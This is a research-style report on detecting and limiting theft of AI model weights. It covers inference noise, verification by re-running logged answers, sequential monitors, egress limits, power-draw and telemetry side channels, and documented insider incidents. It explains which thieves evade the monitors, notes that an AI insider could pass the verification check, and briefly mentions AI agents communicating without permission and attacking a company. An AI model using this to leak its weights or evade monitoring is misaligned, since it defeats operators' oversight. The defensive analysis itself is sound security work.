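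Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a GPU, that order can depend on the batch, the group of requests processed together. In September 2025, Horace He identified this as the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently, in a post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025), a software developer, had believed the usual explanation, that parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but was convinced by He's argument that the batch size changes with the number of requests on the server. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. This variation is ambient noise, as is a neighbor's cache activity.

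Most rounding differences don't change a model's answer. They do so only where two tokens are almost tied, but the rest of the answer can then be different. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests that ran prompts 50 times on an 8-billion-parameter model under different batching conditions. The simplest test produced three or four different answers, and the hardest produced up to 18. In a larger experiment, Xin, Feng and colleagues found in *Detent* (2026) that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

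### Re-running a sample of answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a design in which a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, checks a random sample of the logged answers, and security staff look into large discrepancies.

The verification server runs each logged answer through the model in a single pass and calculates, for each position, which token the seed should have picked given the text so far. Generating the answer again would be less reliable, because one harmless difference near the beginning could change everything after it. The single pass also saves money, since it typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer did.

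The sample can be small. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, however many answers the service sends. The operator has to check about 12,500 answers to have the same chance of including at least 100 that carry stolen data.

The team's program must still detect a bad answer once it is in the sample. To do this, it estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, given the seed and the usual rounding differences. It labels a token safe if this likelihood is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it labels the token suspicious if the model ranked it among the most likely candidates and dangerous if it did not.

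Rinberg and colleagues counted how many different tokens the check would accept at each position, rather than simulating particular thefts. This count limits how much information any thief could send without failing the check. A position where the check accepts only one token carries no information. They found that rounding made more than one token possible at only about 2 percent of positions.

They tested this on 500 real chat prompts with four public models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, the limit came to less than 0.5 percent of what the same traffic could have carried without the check. A thief who wanted to avoid detection would therefore need at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, a service sends out a terabyte a day, and the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model rises from about a day to more than 200 days. By then the stolen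 model may have lost much of its value.

This is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leakage to be much lower. But the prompts came from ordinary conversations, and the researchers leave open how far the limit would rise if a thief chose the prompts.

For this result, the paper reports a false-alarm rate below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the list of contributions. The program judges one token at a time. If false alarms are independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01 percent per token, and more than 99 percent would at 1 percent. Even the lower rate would flag about 50,000 of every million honest answers, and almost all flagged answers would be honest because of the base-rate effect.

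Security staff therefore cannot investigate every flagged token. Rinberg and colleagues suggest adding up the scores by user, request or machine, but leave the choice to the operator. The operator could also respond automatically with mild measures, such as regenerating a failed answer before it is sent or temporarily slowing the accounts and machines with the most suspicious tokens.

### What the check has to trust

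All these figures assume that the thief controls only the server that writes the answers. The verification server must be uncompromised, and the logs must accurately record what left the building. The thief must not be able to predict which answers will be checked or influence the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues also rule out side channels and physical theft. They point out that a verification server is easier to isolate than the servers it checks because it doesn't have to be fast or send out much data. An operator that cannot afford a separately maintained system could run the checks on a copy of its software from before the break-in.

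The check is also much better suited to catching tampered software than a misbehaving model. Rinberg and colleagues note that it gives no protection if revealing its own weights is the model's intended behavior, because the trusted copy would then make the same choices as the original. An AI model acting as an insider could therefore pass the check unless it also changed the software around it.

### Adding up weak evidence

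Almost a year later, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) took up the problem of when to raise an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues had left to the operator. A patient thief may never do any single thing suspicious enough to justify an alarm. But if the operator raises an alarm at the first odd token, honest traffic will eventually trigger one too. The researchers wanted a monitor that could run indefinitely with only a small chance of ever raising a false alarm.

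Their monitor treats each answer as a bet against the server's honesty. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after every answer by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a certain kind of warning sign and 0 if it does not. q is a cautious estimate of how often a clean server's answers contain that sign, which the operator measures beforehand, when it knows the server is clean. The bet size, λ, depends only on earlier answers. If the server is clean, E averages no more than 1, so the score does not tend to grow.

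For example, suppose that 10 percent of honest answers contain the sign and that λ stays at 2. An answer with the sign multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without it multiplies the score by 0.8. At the honest rate, these multipliers average 1. If tampering raises the rate to 30 percent, no single answer is remarkable, but the score typically reaches 200 after about 35 answers.

The monitor raises an alarm when a server's score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from probability, the chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring q, which limits each monitor's total risk of a false alarm to 1 percent for as long as it runs. An operator that gave each of 10,000 machines its own monitor should therefore expect no more than about 100 false alarms over the monitors' lifetime. Axelsson's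 arithmetic gave 8,640 false alarms a day for power readings from a cluster of that size.

When an answer contains an unexpected token, the researchers look at how far the expected token was ahead of its closest alternative. Rounding easily explains a difference when the two were nearly tied, but rarely when the expected token had a clear lead. Counting every unexpected token as a warning sign would be almost useless, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The researchers use seven versions of their warning sign, with different definitions of a clear lead, and average the scores.

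### A thousand honest streams

For each of four public models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 250 honest answers to set up the monitor and another 250 to test it. They drew answers at random from the test set to make 1,000 streams of 250 answers each. None of these streams set off an alarm on any model.

For comparison, they also applied the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule flagged between 98 and 100 percent of the honest streams. The result is weak evidence against the classifier itself, which came without a rule for raising alarms. If only four of the 250 test answers contained a dangerous token, a stream of 250 random draws would include at least one of the four about 98 percent of the time. Even a low error rate per answer can therefore flag nearly every honest stream when a single error raises the alarm.

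For each model, the thousand streams all reshuffle the same 250 answers, so they show that the result did not depend on a lucky order, but not how the monitor would perform with different customers or new software. The servers in the test also handled one request at a time, which removed the changing batches that He had identified as the main cause of variation. The remaining noise came from other differences between writing an answer and checking it. A busy commercial server may well have a higher noise floor. The 1 percent guarantee holds only if the operator measures honest behavior under the conditions in which the monitor will run, and the researchers say that changes to the prompts or the software may require new measurements.

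The team also simulated thefts. When the thief did not know the seeds, the monitor detected the theft in every stream on all four models, usually within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seeds could imitate ordinary variation more closely, and the outcome then depended on the model. The last column of the table gives the results for the fastest of the three leaks the team tried with this second thief.

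| Model | Honest tokens that differ when re-run | Honest answers with at least one difference | Streams with theft detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 1.7% |

The fastest leaks on Qwen3-32B and OLMoE-1B-7B ran at almost the same speed, yet the monitor caught all of those on Qwen3-32B and hardly any on OLMoE-1B-7B. The two models in the lower rows produce noisier output even without a leak, including where the expected token had a clear lead, so the monitor had to tolerate more variation. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. A tiny rounding difference might have a large effect by sending a token through different parts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because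 the four models also differ in other ways, including the software that runs them. They recommend that operators measure the noise for each combination of model and serving software, because they consider it a property of the two together.

The monitor missed most slow leaks. At the lowest rate tested, it caught 5.6 percent of streams on Qwen3-32B and none on the other models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model sufficiently but would not prevent the theft of small secrets. Their simulated thefts relied on an outside accomplice who could see the model's probabilities for its most likely tokens. Several large providers do not show customers these probabilities, which makes such a theft harder but not impossible.

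### Taking the noise away

An operator can also reduce the noise itself by making the model's answers repeatable. The new kernels released with He's post (kernels are the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations) add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these kernels produced identical answers in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B.

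Early methods for making answers repeatable slowed inference considerably. LMSYS cites a slowdown of 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines' version. LMSYS built the kernels into the serving program SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent. Tests that had produced up to 18 different answers then produced only one. LMSYS still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could slow down everyone else's requests and cut throughput by 56 percent, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The paper described repeatable inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

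The repeatability was also less complete than it appeared. Besides varying the batch size, a real server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse earlier work on the same text. When *Vosti* (2026) varied these as well, the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in the scores that a model gives to candidate tokens. Not all of these mismatches would change the answer, but a monitor designed around perfect repeatability would need to allow for the ones that did.

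In November 2026, Xin and colleagues removed most of the slowdown caused by making results repeatable. They observed that many fast kernels already give consistent results, and that the variation comes from software that chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices before the server starts. On two large models on four GPUs, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. One of the models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, on which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor had missed every theft by the better-informed thief.

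When a separate program recalculates the probabilities of tokens that a server has already produced, between 1 and 48 percent of the probabilities normally match exactly. In the team's tests, Detent also made all of them match. A verification server makes the same kind of comparison, and Xin and colleagues list checking by re-running among the uses that need repeatable answers.

Nobody appears to have tested a theft monitor on a server designed to give repeatable answers. If answers were repeatable, a single unexpected token would be evidence of theft or a fault, and the operator would not need to collect weak evidence over hundreds of answers. But the verification server would need the same type of GPU, kernels and settings as the server it checks. This conflicts with the advice to keep the verification server simple and separate, since a flaw in the shared software could let a thief into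 both machines. An operator may prefer to tolerate a little noise in exchange for a more independent check.

Most of the demand for repeatability is unrelated to theft. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a training program then recalculates their probabilities. Small differences between the original and recalculated probabilities can ruin the training. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, a normal training run collapsed while the repeatable one remained stable. *Vosti* reports that DeepSeek has built repeatable kernels into the training software for its V4 model. AI companies may therefore unintentionally remove some of the noise that could hide a theft.

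### Limits that do not depend on detection

An egress limit has no noise floor, raises no false alarms, and works even if the operator never notices the theft. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, for example, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, whatever method they used.

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting how much data can leave AI servers (egress limits). According to the summary in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the operator would allow only as much outgoing data as its customers need, and would compress the model's answers to reduce that amount further. Anthropic adopted egress limits in 2025.

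The minimum time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the daily limit on outgoing data. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for customers. If the outgoing data is uncompressed text and the operator also re-runs answers, so that a thief can use at most 0.5 percent of the allowance without being noticed, the minimum rises to 20,000 days. Such a limit does not protect keys, because they are small enough to fit within it.

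The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues places a limit of this kind around the part of a facility that holds the weights. It requires hardware to enforce the limit, which should then hold even if a thief has taken over the software undetected. The draft does not set a number. Operators are to choose one that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of the model and the threats they expect.

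It also states that the models must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator has to use other controls. Brown and colleagues' estimates of customer use show how much this depends on the product. They assume an average customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For a million customers, that is 30 gigabytes a day, about 3 percent of a one-terabyte model. If each customer also receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video, the daily total is more than a thousand times the size of the model, and a cap that let it all through would offer no protection.

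An operator can get around this by moving the boundary. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the machines that turn its output into speech or pictures, so that only the model's own output crosses the protected boundary. The SL5 draft similarly advises operators to process results before they leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending only a summary.

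### Smaller outputs and smaller weights

Two studies from 2026 show that compression can move this margin in either direction. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues studied how far an operator can shrink legitimate answers. They used language models to predict the text, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store, and reduced answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any information. When they also let the model rewrite its answers more concisely, the answers shrank to 3 or 4 percent of their original size. On a mathematics benchmark, choosing the most compressible answers hardly affected accuracy.

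Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, then asks a large model inside the boundary ten yes-or-no questions about it. On the easier benchmarks, this corrected between 23 and 72 percent of the answers that the small model got wrong and the large model got right. On the harder ones, it corrected between 7 and 38 percent. On several of the easier benchmarks, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Much of the improvement on those benchmarks therefore came from the small model checking its work rather than from the large model's answers. The method has not been tested on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

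Both the prediction method and the question method work only if the two sides calculate exactly the same values. A small rounding difference can make a compressed answer unreadable, so repeatable inference would help with egress limits as well as detection.

Brown and colleagues studied the compression of weights, which helps the thief. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work quickly, while a thief can accept a great deal of extra work afterward to repair the damage. Under those conditions, the researchers made a small model more than ten times smaller with little loss of quality. They suspect that larger models would shrink further, but did not fully evaluate this. They also tried training a model to resist compression, which made a modest difference of 3 to 10 percent.

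An operator should therefore compare its limit with the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the files on its disks. If a thief can shrink the weights tenfold, the 100 days in the earlier example become 10. Shrinking the legitimate output tenfold and lowering the limit to match would restore the 100 days. Every improvement in compression helps the thief, but it helps the operator only if the operator lowers the limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also warn that their methods could help someone send more stolen information per bit.

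The SL5 condition is easiest to meet in a cluster without outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues have such a cluster in mind, since they expect the most valuable models to work mainly on AI research inside the company, where the results that need to leave the cluster may be short. A cap is much harder to meet when several sites train one model together, because they have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. The draft requires operators to move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media, and acknowledges that this could make such training infeasible.

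## Power draw and telemetry in consolidated facilities

A cap on outgoing data covers only what passes through a facility's network connections. Information can also leak through the power feed, where the current rises and falls with the computing work inside. When a single training run fills the building, it can cause most of that variation, which an outsider can measure without access to the computers.

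### Why thousands of chips rise and fall together

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, uses production data to describe how power draw rises and falls during large training jobs. The GPUs draw close to their maximum rated power while they compute. Their draw can fall nearly to the idle level while they exchange results, and none of them can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. The cycle takes about a second in some jobs and tens of seconds in others. Saving a checkpoint causes a similar but less frequent dip.

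The building's total power draw therefore follows the pattern of a single GPU, scaled up many thousands of times. Choukse and colleagues put the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 667 watts at the grid for each H100 GPU, or 66.7 megawatts if 100,000 of them switch in step. If the same GPUs switched at unrelated times, the total would typically vary by less than 0.1 megawatts.

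Grid engineers worry about these swings because generators and long transmission lines can resonate at similar frequencies. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second.

Other workloads draw power differently from training. In NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, maps of power use across a cluster look random for traditional workloads and show solid bands for training. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not produce fluctuations like those of training. Its power draw follows customer demand. In the simulations of *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a facility's total power draw rose and fell in daily, weekly and seasonal cycles.

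Running a mixture of jobs can partly smooth power demand. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) modeled GPUs shared between inference and queued jobs that could wait. The queued jobs filled the capacity that customers left idle, which reduced the overall variation, but fast changes in demand remained.

### Listening to the neighbors

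Earlier studies of power use in shared data centers had to deal with much more unrelated activity. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) examined buildings where tenants install their own servers and share the power supply and cooling. Operators often sell more power capacity than they have, because tenants rarely all reach their peak at once. A hostile tenant who knew when the others were near their peak could overload the supply, so the team tested whether a tenant could detect those times.

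A previous study had inferred other tenants' power draw from the heat of their servers, but heat from distant servers can take more than a minute to arrive, and many modern data centers contain it. Islam and colleagues used sound, because servers' fans run faster and louder when the servers draw more power. The room's air conditioning was often much louder than the fans, but it gave the tenants little protection because most of its noise was at other frequencies and the team could filter it out. The overlapping noise of many servers protected them somewhat more. Even after the team had separated this noise into groups, the method detected 54 percent of the periods the team was looking for, and only 48 percent of its detections were correct.

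Other customers' electricity use can also hide a computing site during the day. Parshall (2026) examines whether inspectors could use grid data to find small, undeclared training sites in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. A site with 16 H100 GPUs would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. At a meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary customers cause sudden changes of 30 to 53 kilowatts during the day, so the site switching on would not stand out. At night, the site's draw would be seven to eight times the noise.

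An inspector with more meters can detect unexplained power use during the day as well as at night. The readings from the lower branches of a network should add up to the reading above them, so subtracting the known loads leaves only the unexplained power. On data from the Caltech campus, this reduced the noise to between 3.6 and 5.3 kilowatts, and a daytime change of 26 kilowatts stood out.

### What a facility's meter reveals

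A large training run is a much easier target than Parshall's small sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for the rhythm of training in a building's total power draw. The program is meant for an outside inspector who does not trust the operator, but an eavesdropper with a good enough meter would have access to the same signal.

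The rhythm is not perfectly regular because every step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheated chip or a congested link can change the pace of the entire job. The program divides a five-minute recording into short overlapping windows and looks for a prominent frequency that drifts slowly from one to the next. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. The detection rate of a simpler test, which searched for a fixed frequency, fell from 98 percent to 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately.

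In these tests, the program detected the main training run every time despite other work in the building, even when the run accounted for only 20 percent of the AI workload's power. The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the run's rhythm. Seven hid the run in at most about a quarter of the recordings. The eighth, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid it in up to 73 percent. When the researchers combined a whole day's recordings, using the same kind of running score as the monitor for stolen weights, they still detected 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. With this disguise, a small model also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

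All of these recordings were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but had to devise their own model of inference because real facility data is proprietary. They also found that a GPU's own power controls can produce a slow rhythm even without training. They expect this to matter less at scale because the controls of separate GPUs are not synchronized. Periodic inference jobs could still set off false alarms.

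Detecting a run reveals little about the model. The sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp attached to a single GPU took ten million readings a second and did not respond to anything slower than 34 cycles per second, so its signal was far more detailed than that of a building's meter. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated meter took 20 readings a second. At 16 bits per reading, it would need almost 800 years to record a terabyte, so the weights cannot leak this way. The building's power draw can still reveal the timing of a run, which a competitor or a foreign government might want to know. The pace of the steps depends partly on model size and hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues did not try to infer either.

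### Smoothing as an accidental defense

Companies have begun to remove the rhythm for the sake of the grid. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods, which companies can combine:

| Method | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives idle GPUs throwaway calculations | Under 5% of performance in Microsoft's version | Wastes energy and may need tuning for each job |
| A minimum power draw programmed into the GPU | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | Leaves a range of at least 20% of the GPU's rated power |
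| Energy storage in the racks | Extra hardware | The start and end of a job would need very large storage |

Meta has tried the software method at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt cluster with 83,000 GPUs. Meta's program keeps throwaway calculations running on each GPU and backs off when the real job needs the chip. The paper reports that the program completely removed training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

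Smoothing of this kind would also hide the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' program detects from an eavesdropper. Like the protection from ambient noise, this benefit is unplanned, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real facility. The pulses disappear in the recording that Meta presents as evidence, but a program that searches five minutes of data for a faint rhythm might still detect what is left of them.

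The closest test is again a simulation, in which Kimpson and colleagues modeled an electrical path that suppresses swings near the frequency of training. Removing half of the swing reduced detection by no more than 2 percentage points. Removing at least 90 percent of it, near the middle of the usual frequency range, reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent. In another test, the simulated operator raised the power draw during the low phases, much as Meta's throwaway calculations do, and the program detected every run at every setting. The researchers did not model energy storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they acknowledge that it would erase the signal.

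Smoothing that satisfies a power company may also fall well short of stopping an eavesdropper. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by 10 megawatts. Parshall lists 0.5 percent as a common accuracy for billing meters, which is half a megawatt at that load. Smoothing can make the start and end of a job more gradual, but the power draw still has to rise and fall.

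An operator could also lose the protection without noticing. The smoothing built into NVIDIA's GB200 wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of similar features in some newer racks at only one to two years. Meta's staff can turn their software on or off with a single setting, and someone might turn it off to gain the last 3 percent of performance.

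Smoothing hides the job from different observers depending on where it happens. Energy storage flattens the load only on the grid side. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter between the storage and the GPUs would still record the full fluctuations, as would a meter on the storage itself. The operator can therefore still see the job clearly when outsiders cannot. Throwaway calculations flatten the GPU's own power draw, so they make the operator's power readings less informative too.

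### Telemetry as a leak

Islam and colleagues needed microphones because they couldn't read the operator's power meters. Anyone who can read a facility's telemetry avoids most of the noise an outsider faces, because the sensors are next to the equipment and measure each part separately.

Intel processors measure their own energy use and update the reading about a thousand times a second. On Linux, any logged-in user could once access these readings. Power attacks had typically required physical access to the machine and specialized equipment, but in *PLATYPUS* (2021), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used the processor's own readings as a side channel. The readings were much coarser than laboratory measurements, but enough statistical analysis made them usable. Intel acknowledged that an attacker might be able to recover secrets such as cryptographic keys.

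Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes two fixes. By default, Linux now lets only administrators read the energy figures. This does not protect programs in enclaves, Intel's protected memory areas, which are meant to keep secrets even from the administrator. When enclaves are in use, the processor therefore adds random noise to the reported energy. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another, and the processor reports anything from 165 to 185 joules for either.

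This engineered noise hinders an eavesdropper more than an ordinary user. Over one-second intervals, the reported power is typically within 2 percent of the true value, which is accurate enough for managing a server. Over a tenth of a second, where an attacker would look for finer detail, the error grows to between 5 and 15 percent. The processor's own power controls still use the exact values. Intel says only that the noise largely reduces the connection between the readings and the data. An attacker who can repeat a measurement may be able to average some of the noise away.

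Performance counters, which record events inside a processor such as completed instructions and cache accesses, pose the same problem. Lou, Chen and colleagues, in *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, studied virtual machines whose memory AMD's hardware encrypts to hide it from the cloud provider, but whose counters the provider could still read. Using four of these counters, the researchers identified which of 45 websites a customer was visiting with 98.6 percent accuracy. They also reconstructed the layers of common neural networks with about 90 percent accuracy.

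A defense called Aegis runs extra instructions inside the customer's virtual machine to disturb the counter readings. It first identifies which counters reveal the most, then sets the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published figures reveal about any individual item. Aegis cut the attacks' accuracy from over 90 percent to 2 percent, about the same as guessing at random among 45 websites. Programs took about 3 percent longer to run and used 7 percent more processor time.

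Some cloud operators have wanted to share telemetry more widely. *Revealing the Unseen* (Turk, Varia and Kellaris, 2017) proposed that the Massachusetts Open Cloud, an academic cloud service, publish how heavily each physical machine was being used. Customers could then choose machines without running their own tests, and researchers could record the conditions of their experiments. But the paper acknowledged that an attacker who had previously needed to probe the hardware could read the published figures instead.

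One position paper suggested moving customers between machines from time to time, and publishing precise past readings but blurring recent ones. An attacker needs to know where a victim is now, whereas most honest users want to know how a machine has performed over time. The paper did not test the idea. It would also suit a dedicated cluster less well, because old readings stay useful to an attacker when the same model runs on the same machines for months.

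### The same readings as a detector

Meta already collects much of the telemetry an operator would need to compare with its job schedule. The company built its power management system to keep circuit breakers from tripping rather than to detect theft, but the system records the draw of each power device every second. It also has data on the size of each job and the machines the job uses.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an operator or inspector could learn from a GPU's standard readings. They sampled nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their program told training apart from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of GPU, without access to the model or its data.

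The researchers then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the program to recognize the disguises. New disguises often worked at first. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of the program's previous version, and up to 94 percent of attempts evaded that version. A retrained program caught between 43 and 87 percent of the attempts it had not seen before. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to disguise, and the final program caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

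The program misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training, an error rate that would still matter in a large cluster. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted inference, it would produce about 300 wrong labels at a time, so the operator would have to combine readings over time or across machines before acting on them.

Total energy use is a weaker check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much undeclared computing a machine could do without using more energy than its declared work might plausibly need. The energy a calculation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values and where the chip stores them, so an honest job has a range of plausible totals. In measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. If the inspector could rerun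 the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6 percent.

An operator has those powers over its own cluster, but none of this work tested for theft. Training is easy to detect because it takes a great deal of computing, whereas copying the weights takes so little that it would hardly affect the power draw. Data traffic readings are more likely to show the copy, although the operator would have to distinguish it from routine checkpoints.

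### Access, detail and integrity

Whether telemetry helps the operator or an insider more depends first on who can read it. Linux's restriction protects against ordinary users, but Lou and colleagues had to defend against whoever runs the host machine. In a dedicated cluster, the insider may be an administrator or an AI agent that helps run the machines. Someone who can read all the telemetry also learns what the operator's monitors treat as normal. An agent that balances the power load needs only the totals for each power device, so the operator does not have to give it every processor's counters.

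The level of detail in the readings also matters. Kimpson and colleagues' program needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only 33 percent of training runs. Meta's power management averages measurements over seven seconds, which is enough to protect circuit breakers and would almost completely smooth out a rhythm of about one cycle a second. Operators can therefore give routine users coarse data and keep the fine data for security staff. Rahman and Tajdari's results with one reading a second show that coarse data still reveals something.

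Finally, the operator must be able to trust the records. An insider who can alter the readings can hide without noise. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if nobody can forge the counters, replace the readings on their way to the monitor or tamper with the monitoring program. Saleh K. (2026) observes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an inspector can trust, and that a capable adversary can modify them. A separate meter on a power cable provides less detail, but software on the GPUs cannot change its readings.

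Comparing readings from independent meters makes power data harder to forge. Meta makes such comparisons for accuracy. The power supplies in its racks consistently report more power than they use, so its engineers correct the readings with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Parshall describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro used the same principle against theft. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. A data center operator could similarly check its racks' readings against the building's supply, provided that no single insider could alter both sets of records.

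## What documented insider and AI-agent incidents show

Laboratory researchers can vary the noise and count how often a thief or an eavesdropper succeeds. Nobody can rerun a real incident with different noise, and the public learns about it mainly from prosecutors and the companies involved, who are not trying to measure noise. Two incidents are documented well enough to compare what a company recorded with what it noticed. In one, a software engineer named Linwei Ding stole secrets about Google's AI data centers. In the other, AI agents at OpenAI communicated without permission and attacked another company.

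### The theft from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, which gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 such files to a personal account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. Google discovered the uploads on December 29, 2023, about nineteen months after the first and eight months after the last.

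The stolen trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but not model weights. The theft came to more than two thousand pages, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Even at a megabyte per page, which is probably too high, two thousand pages would be 2 gigabytes, or a five-hundredth of a one-terabyte model. Over almost a year, that is about 6 megabytes a day.

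A theft this small needs hardly any ambient noise to hide it, and an egress limit designed to protect weights would not stop it. The documents also did not have to pass through a cluster's gateways, because Ding could read them on his work laptop. The case fits RAND's warning that know-how is harder to protect than weights.

According to the indictment, Google logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to outside storage services, and a separate system monitored certain transfers for signs of data loss. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked a database of badge scans and logins. Prosecutors had a reason to describe this monitoring favorably, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. But Google did have the logs, because it later used them to find the uploads.

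On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Prosecutors do not describe any search of his older activity at that point.

Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, reports that this information came from a tip. Google then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

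Searching the older logs immediately after the interview, instead of three weeks later, might have prevented Ding from downloading the stolen files to his own computer. According to the Justice Department's press release, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after the interview. By then, though, the files had been in his personal account for months.

### Whether busy traffic hid the uploads

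Prosecutors say the way Ding copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection. They therefore attribute the delay to disguise rather than to cover from other employees' ordinary activity. They do not say how many files other employees were uploading, or whether anyone dismissed an alarm about Ding from the monitoring system.

Ordinary activity may still have helped hide Ding's uploads. When Google searched the logs in December 2023, it already knew whose activity to check. Before that, it would have had to pick out one employee's uploads from everyone else's, which is much harder because theft is rare. Ding uploaded an average of about three files a day, which may not have looked unusual for an engineer. This explanation is plausible, but nothing in the charges confirms it.

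It is also unclear why Google caught the December upload so quickly. Ding was in China at the time, which might have attracted attention, but he had also spent almost five months there during the earlier period. Google may have improved its monitoring in between, or the later upload may have been easier to recognize.

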